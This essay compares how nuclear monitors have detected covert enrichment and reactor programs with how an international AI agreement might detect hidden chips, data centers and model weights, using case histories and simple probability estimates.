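The accounting methods that inspectors use for plutonium have no equivalent for model weights. If a state declares 800 kg of plutonium and inspectors weigh 700, they know that some is missing, but copying a model file leaves the original in place. An inspector can use a hash to confirm that a file is the declared model, but not that it is the only copy. A government that shuts down an illegal data center therefore cannot be sure that it has eliminated every copy of the models trained there.

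The copy needs chips to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them and fits on two ordinary eight-chip servers, which together would draw about 16 kilowatts. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so one running copy of a very large model could narrowly escape monitoring.

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a state's hidden stock is as useful decades later. Hidden model weights don't decay, but the advantage they give disappears as other developers catch up, perhaps within a year or two at recent rates of progress.

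### What is left afterwards

Nuclear work contaminates the place where it happens. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimeter across contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for an instrument to measure the share of uranium-235. The half-life of uranium-235 is about 700 million years, so the share stays effectively the same after the particle settles.

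In 2003 the IAEA used this method at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran at first refused to allow sampling, and when inspectors took samples that August, they noticed considerable changes to the building since their visit in March. The cloths still picked up particles of low-enriched uranium and HEU that did not match the material Iran had declared. The samples helped to expose the secret workshop, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there without reporting them, according to the IAEA's report to its Board of Governors that November. Iran blamed the HEU on second-hand parts from abroad, and the agency later found that the evidence on balance supported this for most of the particles.

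A data center keeps no comparable record. The memory on an AI chip loses its contents soon after the power goes off. An operator can overwrite a storage drive, or encrypt it from the start and later delete the key. An inspector who arrived a week after a secret training run would find chips that looked exactly like ones that had been serving users.

Any lasting trace of the run would therefore have to come from records made at the time. Cankaya's hashes would be such a record, and the monitor would already hold them when the dispute began. A grid operator that archives its measurements may have a record of the power swings, although the operator would probably answer to the same government that runs the secret program. The staff would also remember what they did. Particles collect in a centrifuge plant even without a treaty, but the taps that make the hashes have to be in place before the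 violation. If an agreement began with unmonitored data centers, inspectors would have no way to sample for earlier runs.

### Whether a hidden model can be used in secret

Defenders of AI verification can reply that a hidden model matters only if someone runs it, which takes chips and produces results that other people may notice. A bomb, by contrast, can stay hidden for decades and still be usable.

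This argument is strong for large-scale use. If each copy of the trillion-parameter model needs 16 H100s, 10,000 copies working at once need 160,000 chips and about 160 MW before cooling. A site of that size is hard to hide. A company that sold access to the model would reveal its existence to every customer. A state that wanted to replace much of its workforce with a secret model would have the same difficulties as one hiding a large training run.

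The argument is weaker for uses that need only a few copies, such as planning a cyberattack or solving a problem in weapons design. The victim of a cyberattack may find traces of it in its own computers, but would still have to show that the attack came from a forbidden model rather than a permitted one or a skilled team. A weapons laboratory can credit a result to its own scientists. A declared data center can also hide a modest amount of forbidden use among its ordinary work. Cankaya treats the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest violation to catch, since the model is legal.

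A hidden model is easier to detect from its results when it is far more capable than the models other developers have. While developers can train larger models each year, a secret model that is slightly ahead will produce little that looks impossible for the others. If a treaty limited declared models to 10^24 FLOP, a model trained with 100 times as much compute could do things that no permitted model could, and its owner would have to use it sparingly to keep it secret. Even then, the monitor would learn of the violation only after the training run that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

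## How long covert nuclear programs stayed hidden

Nuclear monitors have often learned of violations late. Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria each worked on secret plants for between one and about 16 years before the public heard of them. The periods in the table start when construction began or, for Libya, when the first centrifuges were delivered. Most starting dates are approximate because they come from old satellite images or later statements by the government in question.

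| Plant | Work began | Publicly known | Years between | How far it had got | Physical signature | Who read it correctly at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea, plutonium reactor at Yongbyon | about 1980 | 1989 | 9 | Running since 1986 | Heat, cooling tower | American analysts, in the early 1980s |
| Iraq, electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya | about 1987 | mid-1991 | 4 | A few of about 90 separators running | Large halls, heavy power supply | Nobody |
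| Libya, centrifuges | 1997 | December 2003 | 6 | Most parts still in boxes | None | American and British intelligence, from purchases |
| Syria, reactor at al-Kibar | about 2001 | April 2008 | 7 | Nearly finished when Israel bombed it in 2007 | Large building near a river, no cooling tower | Israel and the United States in 2007, from photographs taken inside |
| Iran, enrichment plant at Natanz | about 2001 | August 2002 | 1 to 2 | Pilot plant being fitted out | Excavation for huge underground halls | American intelligence, reportedly |
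| North Korea, suspected enrichment plant at Kangson | about 2002 | 2018 | 16 | Probably enriching for years | One large, ordinary-looking hall | American intelligence, reportedly years earlier |
| Iran, enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 | Tunnels dug, no centrifuges | Tunneling into a mountain | American, British and French intelligence |
| North Korea, enrichment plant at Yongbyon | April 2009 | November 2010 | 1.5 | About 2,000 centrifuges installed | New roof, cooling units | Nobody in public |

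The median gap is about five years, but the programs behind the plants stayed hidden for longer. Iran started work on centrifuges in 1985, 17 years before Natanz became public, and Libya and North Korea each spent about two decades on enrichment before they were exposed. Research and small workshops need little space or power, so a monitor usually has a chance to detect a program only when the state starts building at scale.

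Programs with strong signatures were not always discovered early. American satellites spotted the Yongbyon reactor within a few years, but nobody recognized the purpose of the Iraqi plant, which would have used hundreds of times more electricity than a centrifuge plant.

The Yongbyon enrichment plant shows that evidence can be weak even when analysts have images of the right building. *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021*, published by the North Korea website 38 North, traces the plant's history. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in April 2009 and soon began converting an old fuel factory. It added a 120-meter hall with a blue roof and did some of the other work under existing roofs, where satellites could not see the layout. In November 2010 it showed the hall to a team led by the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker and claimed a capacity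 of 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, enough for about one and a half bombs.

Once analysts knew which building to watch, they found small signs of activity, such as vapor from cooling units, stains on the roof and melted snow above the stations that heat UF6. The cooling units would run whether or not the centrifuges did, so the melted snow was better evidence that the centrifuges were running. At full capacity, the plant should have received or shipped 300 to 400 large gas cylinders since 2012, but 38 North found no such transfers in its images. Either the plant had run well below capacity or the cylinders had moved when no satellite was overhead.

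### Iraq: a plant built to use 100 megawatts

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started up. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium, mainly by electromagnetic separation. In this method, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter uranium-235 atoms curve slightly more sharply and land in a separate collector. The United States had used these machines, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It soon stopped enriching uranium with them because they used so much electricity to make so little material.

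At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq built halls for about 90 separators. The finished plant would have drawn more than 100 MW to make around 15 kg of HEU a year, roughly half a significant quantity. A workshop of 1,000 P-2 centrifuges would make about twice as much HEU a year with 0.2 MW.

Iraq hid the power supply to its plant at Tarmiya by running buried cables from a substation several kilometers away, so the site lacked the power lines and transformers that analysts would expect. It did not build a security fence because the plant already lay inside a military zone. Analysts also had little reason to look for calutrons, which they considered obsolete. They expected Iraq to use centrifuges, and its purchases in Europe confirmed that it was trying to.

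Throughout this period, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear center about twice a year to check declared reactor fuel. Scientists were testing separators in other buildings there that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

Only a few separators at Tarmiya had started by the time the Gulf War began in January 1991, so the plant never gave off close to 100 MW of heat, and a thermal satellite would have found little. An analyst could have seen large new halls with no obvious purpose, but Iraq had many such buildings.

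When the air war against Iraq started, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than 20. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear material, but it denied having an enrichment program. IAEA inspectors toured Tarmiya in May and left without knowing what it was for. An Iraqi engineer who had fled to American forces then described the separators used to enrich uranium, and a Manhattan Project veteran recognized the equipment in the inspectors' photographs. In late June, inspectors at a military camp near Fallujah photographed trucks driving away with huge magnet parts while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in early July.

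The discovery depended on Iraq losing a war and having to admit inspectors to undeclared sites. Without the war, Tarmiya would have become much easier to detect as more separators started, but nobody can say how soon an analyst would have understood what it was.

### Fordow: a plant found before it ran

Fordow is an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA that it decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant, but the agency had information that work started in 2006. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each produce roughly one SWU a year, so Fordow would have needed almost two years to make enough HEU for a bomb from natural uranium. With reactor-grade uranium as the feed, it could have made enough in a year.

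On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA by letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. American officials said they had followed the site for several years but had only recently become confident of its purpose. They thought Iran had written the letter because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Iran said it had declared the plant earlier than it had to.

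That legal dispute determines whether excavating a site for an undeclared nuclear plant is a violation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a June report on Iran, describes the two versions of the rule, known as Code 3.1. The original version requires a state to submit a plant's design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrives, so the state can legally build the plant in secret until then. The modified version requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 and announced in 2007 that it was returning to the original, which the IAEA said it could not do on its own.

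Inspectors visited Fordow in October 2009 and found construction well advanced but no centrifuges. The tunnels were the site's only physical signature at the time, and Iran also digs tunnels for missiles and ammunition, so satellite images alone could not have identified the plant. The discovery of Natanz in 2002 had given American intelligence a reason to look for a second plant, an advantage it had lacked in Iraq.

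Early discovery let the IAEA watch Fordow from the start, but it did not stop Iran from finishing the plant and enriching uranium there from about the end of 2011. In January 2023, inspectors made an unannounced inspection and found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling them. Swipe samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, well above the 60% that Iran had declared. Iran said unintended fluctuations had caused the higher enrichment.

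### What inspectors could do after 1991

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked that declared material was where the state said it was. Iraq's covert program led governments to widen that task. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog 2025) argues that detection tends to improve in bursts after crises, as it did here. Three changes let inspectors make more use of physical signatures.

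Environmental sampling, the search for stray particles of nuclear material, helped to expose Iran's Kalaye workshop in 2003. It had already been useful in North Korea in 1992, the first year of inspections there. North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportions of the two show roughly when each batch was separated. The IAEA made sampling part of its routine inspections in the mid-1990s.

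The Additional Protocol of 1997 made it easier for inspectors to choose where to take samples. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including centrifuge workshops that hold no uranium, and must let inspectors into other places on short notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the usual sequence, in which a national intelligence agency gives the IAEA a tip, the IAEA compares it with its own information, and inspectors then visit the site. The protocol makes such a visit politically much easier. Under it, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door.

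The other change was that the IAEA and private researchers gained access to good satellite images. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) that in 2010 the sharpest images most providers sold at an affordable price had a resolution of about one meter. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimeters, and others can photograph the whole planet every day at 50 centimeters.

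In 2021, private researchers used such images to find fields with room for 320 new missile silos in China. A colleague of Korda's had spotted a training area in a state television video, where inflatable domes covered the building work. The domes protected the silos from the weather and blocked the view from satellites. Few other structures looked like them, so the researchers searched for more domes and found the other fields within a month. China did not have to declare the silos, but the case shows that a cover can become a signature when a state uses the same one everywhere. Syria disguised its reactor at al-Kibar more effectively, using plain walls and a false roof to hide the distinctive outline of a North Korean-style design.

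These changes help inspectors confirm or dismiss an existing suspicion, but none of them makes a centrifuge plant easier to find from a distance.

### How good the record is

Baker reviewed how well monitors have detected violations of treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used monitoring system has had no known major failure. For example, the network of some 300 stations that monitors for nuclear tests detected all six of North Korea's.

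The older IAEA safeguards, designed to check declared plants, did much worse. They missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. Baker finds that the associated weapons programs were all "discovered or abandoned" before they produced a bomb, and that no state has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea, a difficult case for this claim, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

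Inspections deserve only part of the credit for that result. Defeat in war exposed Iraq's program, intelligence services exposed Libya's, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor years before the IAEA concluded that the site had "very likely" held one. Iraq also came closer to diverting a bomb's worth of HEU than Baker's summary suggests. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract HEU from the reactor fuel that inspectors were checking at Tuwaitha. The IAEA found nothing missing that November. Bombing stopped the project before Iraq had extracted any HEU, so Baker can fairly say that nobody has diverted a bomb's worth from a safeguarded plant, but Iraq was within a few months of doing so.

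The improved system has hardly been tested. Baker knows of no state that built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while applying the Additional Protocol. His one exception is Iran, where inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspicious sites and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. One success in one attempt is consistent with any detection rate above 5%, at 95% confidence. Iran may not count as a full success, because the IAEA concluded in May 2025 that several of the undeclared sites belonged to a program that Iran had run until the early 2000s, in which case inspectors would have found old contamination rather than current work.

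Ruling out a covert program also takes a long time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Most of the 60 probably had no undeclared activity, but the agency had not yet reached that conclusion.

#### Programs that nobody found

A table of discovered programs leaves out those that are still hidden, which makes the typical time in hiding look too short. In 2017, the table would have had no row for Kangson, and the median would have been four years instead of five. Kangson's status is still not fully settled, because no inspector has been there.

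Baker gives two reasons to think that few covert programs have stayed secret for good. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to tell somebody about it, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. South Africa illustrates the second reason and the limits of the first. It built six bombs in the 1980s and later took them apart, but President F. W. de Klerk confirmed this only in 1993. Until then, foreign governments had suspected but not known what the country had built. South Africa built the bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so this was not a failure to catch a treaty member.

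These reasons are much weaker for a state that wants the option of building a bomb. Such a state can secretly keep a small enrichment plant or a store of material, and it has that option as long as nobody finds out.

The cases also come from a self-selected group of states. Allison and Herzog draw on the political scientist Vipin Narang, who distinguishes states that hide a weapons program from those that build up a legal nuclear industry and postpone deciding whether to build weapons. Governments that expect monitors to catch them tend to take the legal route, so the covert programs come mostly from governments that expected to avoid detection. The record might therefore contain many long-hidden programs even if monitoring deters most would-be cheats.

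#### Two dates for every discovery

The table gives the date when the public learned of each plant. Governments often knew earlier and kept quiet to protect their sources, gather more evidence or avoid a crisis. American images of the Yongbyon reactor predate the press reports by several years. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002, but American intelligence was reportedly already watching it. The group described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. That December, independent analysts used satellite images to work out that it was for enrichment.

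The public dates therefore overstate how long an intelligence service takes to find a plant. They may be closer to what matters for a treaty, because a government that knows about a plant but cannot say so has trouble persuading others to act. The gap between detection and public disclosure is also largest where the intelligence was best, so subtracting a fixed number of years would not correct the record.

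### A model of hiding against detecting

Allison and Herzog tried to estimate how the odds might change as technology improves. Their model is a simulation with assumed inputs, and they write that it is "not intended as a predictive tool". It gives one score, P, to the technologies that help a state hide a program, and another, D, to those that help monitors find it. The expected number of attempts that escape detection over T years is

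R(T) = ∫ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(detection at time t)] dt

where λ is the rate at which states start secret programs, and the integral runs from 0 to T. The probability of detection falls as P − D rises, to a minimum of 10%. The chance of at least one undetected program is 1 − e^(−R).

The scores start at P = 20 and D = 50. Monitors get two modest improvements in ten years, while the hiding technologies improve at one of three speeds. The table shows the resulting ten-year probabilities. The middle column assumes that states make more attempts once hiding has become much easier. The last column keeps that assumption and adds three large improvements in detection, starting in the first year.

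| Early doubling time of hiding technologies | Constant rate of attempts | More attempts as hiding gets easier | The same, with large early investment in detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

The inputs largely determine these figures. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 attempts a year, so without the extra attempts R cannot exceed 0.45 in ten years, and the probability cannot exceed 36% however much hiding improves. They chose the steepness of the detection curve to match the IAEA's goal of detecting 90% of significant diversions, which is a target for declared material, not a measured result. With their starting scores, the formula puts the probability of detection today above 99.99%, which is hard to reconcile with Kangson.

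The model assumes 0.05 attempts a year. The supporting evidence is a count of four secret programs that came to light between 1991 and 2024, those of Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. This gives 0.11 a year, or 0.06 without the two that began before 1991. The count leaves out Libya, which would raise the second figure to about 0.09. It also uses discoveries to estimate attempts. If monitors had found only 60% of the programs, 0.06 discoveries a year would mean 0.1 attempts, twice the assumed rate.

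One of the sensitivity tests also looks wrong. Allison and Herzog report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. In their formula, that change would lower the undetected share only from 90% to 85%, which cuts the risk by about 6%.

The ranking of the results is more believable than their size. Early investment in detection helps much more when hiding technologies improve slowly, because if they improve quickly, they outpace detection within a couple of years even with that investment.

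### What the IAEA can still verify in Iran

Iran's nuclear program had been one of the most closely watched in the world. Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors left, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on some of the sites.

The IAEA's June 2026 report lists 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, plus one other location that holds nuclear material. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station during that reporting period. They could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges, or whether Iran had stopped enriching. Nothing had changed by 13 November, when the agency reported that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take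 ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA's Board of Governors had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years.

The greatest concern is Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60%. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of it on the day the bombing started. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and calculated the rest from operating records. By the IAEA's yardstick, that is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, which adds that the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes only about 1% of the separative work needed to reach 90% from natural uranium, so a plant for this last step could be tiny, which would make it much harder to find than Fordow.

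Nobody outside Iran has counted its centrifuges recently. The IAEA lost access to the workshops that make and assemble them in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The agency says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared sites until Iran applies the protocol again. Even an accurate count of the centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow before the strikes would not have ruled out a store elsewhere.

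Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In its November report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a network of tunnels where Iran also stored highly enriched uranium.

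The IAEA now monitors these sites mainly by satellite. In February it told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran may have been moving the uranium, clearing rubble or strengthening the entrance, and the IAEA cannot tell which from images.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's Board of Governors on 19 November that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied ten days later that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks. He also said Iran had built underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to bomb them (The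 Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

Older measurements have become steadily less useful because inspectors have lost access. Their June 2025 figure of 440.9 kg still limits how much 60% uranium Iran could have had then, but it does not rule out that Iran has enriched more since. If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever Iran shows them and compare it with that figure. Any shortfall could be uranium that the bombs buried or scattered, or that Iran has hidden, and finding out which may take years of digging and sampling.

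## How far the nuclear odds carry over to AI

The eight nuclear plants in the table above stayed hidden from the public for a combined total of about 47 years, using midpoints for uncertain dates. Eight discoveries in 47 years give roughly a 17% chance of discovery per plant per year. If one more plant had gone undiscovered for 20 years, the rate would fall to 12%. If intelligence services typically found a plant one year before the public heard of it, the rate would rise to 20%.

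The calculations below use 20%. This figure and the other probabilities in them are illustrations, since nobody has measured such rates for AI.

### Months instead of years

If the yearly chance of detection p stays constant, the chance of detection within t years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If a monitor has a 20% chance of detecting a covert program each year, it has an 83% chance of detecting one that lasts eight years and a 7% chance of detecting a four-month training run.

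| Yearly chance of detection | Four months | One year | Three years | Eight years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% | 10% | 27% | 57% |
| 20% | 7% | 20% | 49% | 83% |
| 50% | 21% | 50% | 88% | over 99% |

The same monitor could therefore catch five out of six eight-year nuclear programs and miss more than nine out of ten four-month training runs.

But a training run is only the last stage of a covert AI program. The state first has to gather chips and prepare a building for them. A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, and the Super Micro smuggling scheme allegedly ran for more than two years before prosecutors brought charges. If the whole program takes two to three years, a 20% chance of detection each year gives a 36% to 49% chance overall.

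The preparations may also be easier to notice than the run. If the yearly chance of detection were 30% during two years of buying and building and 10% during a four-month run, the total chance of detection would be 53%, and the run would add less than two percentage points. A monitor with a limited budget would do better to watch the purchases and construction than the computing.

This reply works best against a state that starts from nothing after an agreement takes effect. A state that already owns chips and data centers can move some of the chips elsewhere, which breaks no rule until there is an agreement. A state that needs only 1,000 H100s can buy them from dealers who deliver within weeks. The long preparation also helps the monitor only once, because a hidden site that has finished one training run can start the next without buying anything.

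### Looking in more than one way

A monitor can improve the odds by looking for the same site in several ways. If three methods each have a 50% chance of success and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

If the three methods always succeed or fail together, the chance is still 50%, and the monitor has gained nothing by paying for three.

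Real detection methods fall somewhere between fully independent and fully redundant, largely because they face the same opponent. Suppose half of all operators are careful and half are careless, and each of three methods catches 20% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones. Each method catches 50% overall. If the methods are otherwise independent, together they catch 99% of the careless operators but only 49% of the careful ones, which averages 74%. A government that expected to get caught would probably not build a secret site, so 49% may be the more realistic figure.

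Some combinations of detection methods work better than others. Combining satellite images with electricity records adds little against an underground site that generates its own power, because the site hides from both. An informant or a chip dealer's sales records can still expose it.

Baker and colleagues build their proposal on this principle. They describe six "largely independent" layers for checking compliance. The three technical layers are security features inside the AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people and consist of whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. They argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. They treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

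The six layers are probably less independent against a hidden site than against a declared one. A network tap or a power sensor works only where somebody has installed it, so neither can find an undeclared building. The technical layers can help with hidden sites only indirectly, by showing that all the known chips are where they should be. The three remaining layers rely on people, and a government can weaken them all at once by hiring loyal staff, isolating them and punishing anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. However, these layers need little preparation.

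### How often a flagged site is the right one

In the earlier example of one hidden site among 1,000, a method with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate produced flags that were correct about 8% of the time. If the false alarm rate were 5%, the method would flag about 50 innocent sites, and less than 2% of its flags would be correct.

A monitor could choose to act only when several methods agree. The chance that a site is the hidden one rises to about 25% if two unrelated methods with these error rates flag it, and to 85% if three do. Requiring all three to agree lowers the detection rate, since they would all flag the hidden site only 73% of the time. A monitor who investigated every site flagged by any of the three would almost certainly investigate the hidden one, but also about 140 innocent ones.

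The number of innocent sites a monitor can investigate depends mainly on access. With a right of entry, inspectors could visit 50 or even 140 sites in a year. The IAEA already applies safeguards at about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Without a right of entry, an intelligence service with 51 suspected sites, 50 of them innocent, would have no quick way to clear the innocent ones.

Nuclear monitors rarely face this problem as severely because they usually start with a tip about a particular site or buyer instead of screening buildings. AI monitors would probably have to start with tips too, except when looking for the largest sites.

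### Deterrence by sabotage

False alarms are more dangerous if states respond to a flag by attacking. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal modeled on nuclear deterrence, relies on the threat of attack. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to military strikes on data centers. Supporters think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another.

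The threat of a strike works only against computing power that rivals can locate. A state that bombed every flagged site in the example above would destroy about 50 wrongly flagged sites along with the hidden one. Even if a bid for dominance would need the largest data centers, which are the easiest to find, a rival would still have to know which of them was training the dangerous model, and nothing visible from outside would show this reliably. A cyberattack does not require knowing a site's location, but the attacker has to get into the right network, which a careful state would disconnect from the internet.

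Threats of sabotage also give states a reason to hide their programs. Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, and Iran's nuclear chief has blamed such threats for his country's underground sites. A state that expected strikes on its data centers would have a similar motive to bury some of them, and doing so would weaken the deterrent over time.

### What researchers expect monitors to find

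Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitor's work into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as smaller sites become dangerous. The other two tasks concern chips the monitor already knows about.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out," although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. That is a low bar, since even a monitor that would find 90% of such sites couldn't rule them out. They give no percentage for the chance of detection, which they think depends partly on what intelligence agencies can do by combining methods. Outsiders can't estimate that well.

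They also argue that if a treaty successfully controlled new chips, the monitor would only have to search for hidden ones at the start, because no more could reach a hidden site afterwards. The nuclear problem is harder in this respect because a secret centrifuge plant can keep making HEU as long as it has uranium. A secret data center can't make chips, so its stock gets older while everyone else's chips improve.

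Koopmanschap and Barten list the measures in eight proposals for an AI agreement. Two of them, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, include no measures for detecting hidden sites.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They are optimistic about verification overall, even if states need it very soon, because inspectors with physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But they assume substantial political will and some participation by the countries under inspection.

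Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, start from four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Developers can split training across small sites with almost no loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work. They then judge which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

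| Type of agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years' effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooling resources for a shared project | yes | yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | no | maybe |
| Rules on what data centers compute | no | yes |
| Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

The "yes" for data centers depends on cooperation. States would have to install special verification hardware in the buildings and set up a data center that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues think monitoring without cooperation is of limited use because a state can't reliably learn what another state's computers are doing, though it can help outsiders see the general pattern of investment in chips and power. Since the report assumes small sites can train large models together, the rules would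 also have to cover small data centers, and somebody would first have to find any that a state did not declare.

### Plan A and the last 1.5% of chips

The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing chips and move them to data centers that the other side's auditors can enter. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wrote some of the plan's text, so his account is sympathetic.

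The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the chips are in giant data centers and partly because manufacturers keep customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the plan, estimate that about 99% of relevant computing power is in large sites that states could declare. Neither figure is the chance of catching a cheat, because finding 98.5% of the chips could still leave one large secret project undetected.

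At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's chips would have been about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three clusters of 100,000. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, so 1.5% would then be 3 million. More specifically, the project estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun one year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. With 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million.

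The 98.5% estimate depends on whether smuggling, and the diversion of chips from legal owners, grows more slowly than chip production. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power at the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world total, so investigators would have had to find at least half of it to reach 98.5%. If the world total grew to 200 million H100-equivalents, the same stock would be only 0.3% of it. The 98.5% estimate also assumes that the US government carries out the plan competently.

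Plan A says monitors would very likely discover a large covert project. One author, answering readers' questions about a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, expected that better technology, including lie detectors, would allow great confidence by 2040 that no such project existed. Without that technology, the author still thought detection very likely, but was less sure.

The plan does not rely on detection alone. According to the plan's calculations, a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage because it would have much less computing power than the declared projects. This gives monitors as much time as they have had with nuclear programs. At the illustrative detection rate of 20% a year, the chance of detection over ten years is 89%. The nuclear odds therefore carry over reasonably well to a large secret project that has to run for a decade, but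 poorly to one that finishes after a single training run.

One objection is that ten years seems far too long for a hidden project to need. In the scenario, development pauses about a year before an unrestricted race would have reached superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, and most AI research is published, so a secret project could read it. The case for ten years is that computing power is a key driver of progress, and the project's 500,000 H100-equivalents would be a four-hundredth of the world's total. If that reasoning is wrong and a much more efficient training method turns up, the project could finish sooner, leaving fewer years to find it.

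The same hidden chips would matter more under a stricter agreement. Three million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^28 operations in four months, 30 times the limit in the loosest training ban among the proposals above. This would be acceptable under Plan A because declared projects would perform many more operations. A co-author of Plan A acknowledges that even 100,000 hidden chips might give a real advantage under an agreement that shut down AI development, though they would give little under Plan A.

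The agreement also has to last. *AI 2040* gives it roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, as Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. A hidden project that needs a decade may therefore outlast the inspections, and its rivals would then lose most of their chances to find it. Friedman's main complaint is that the scenario assumes the political change its policy depends on. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A happening at only 3% to 15%.

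### Whether the nuclear comparison is the right one

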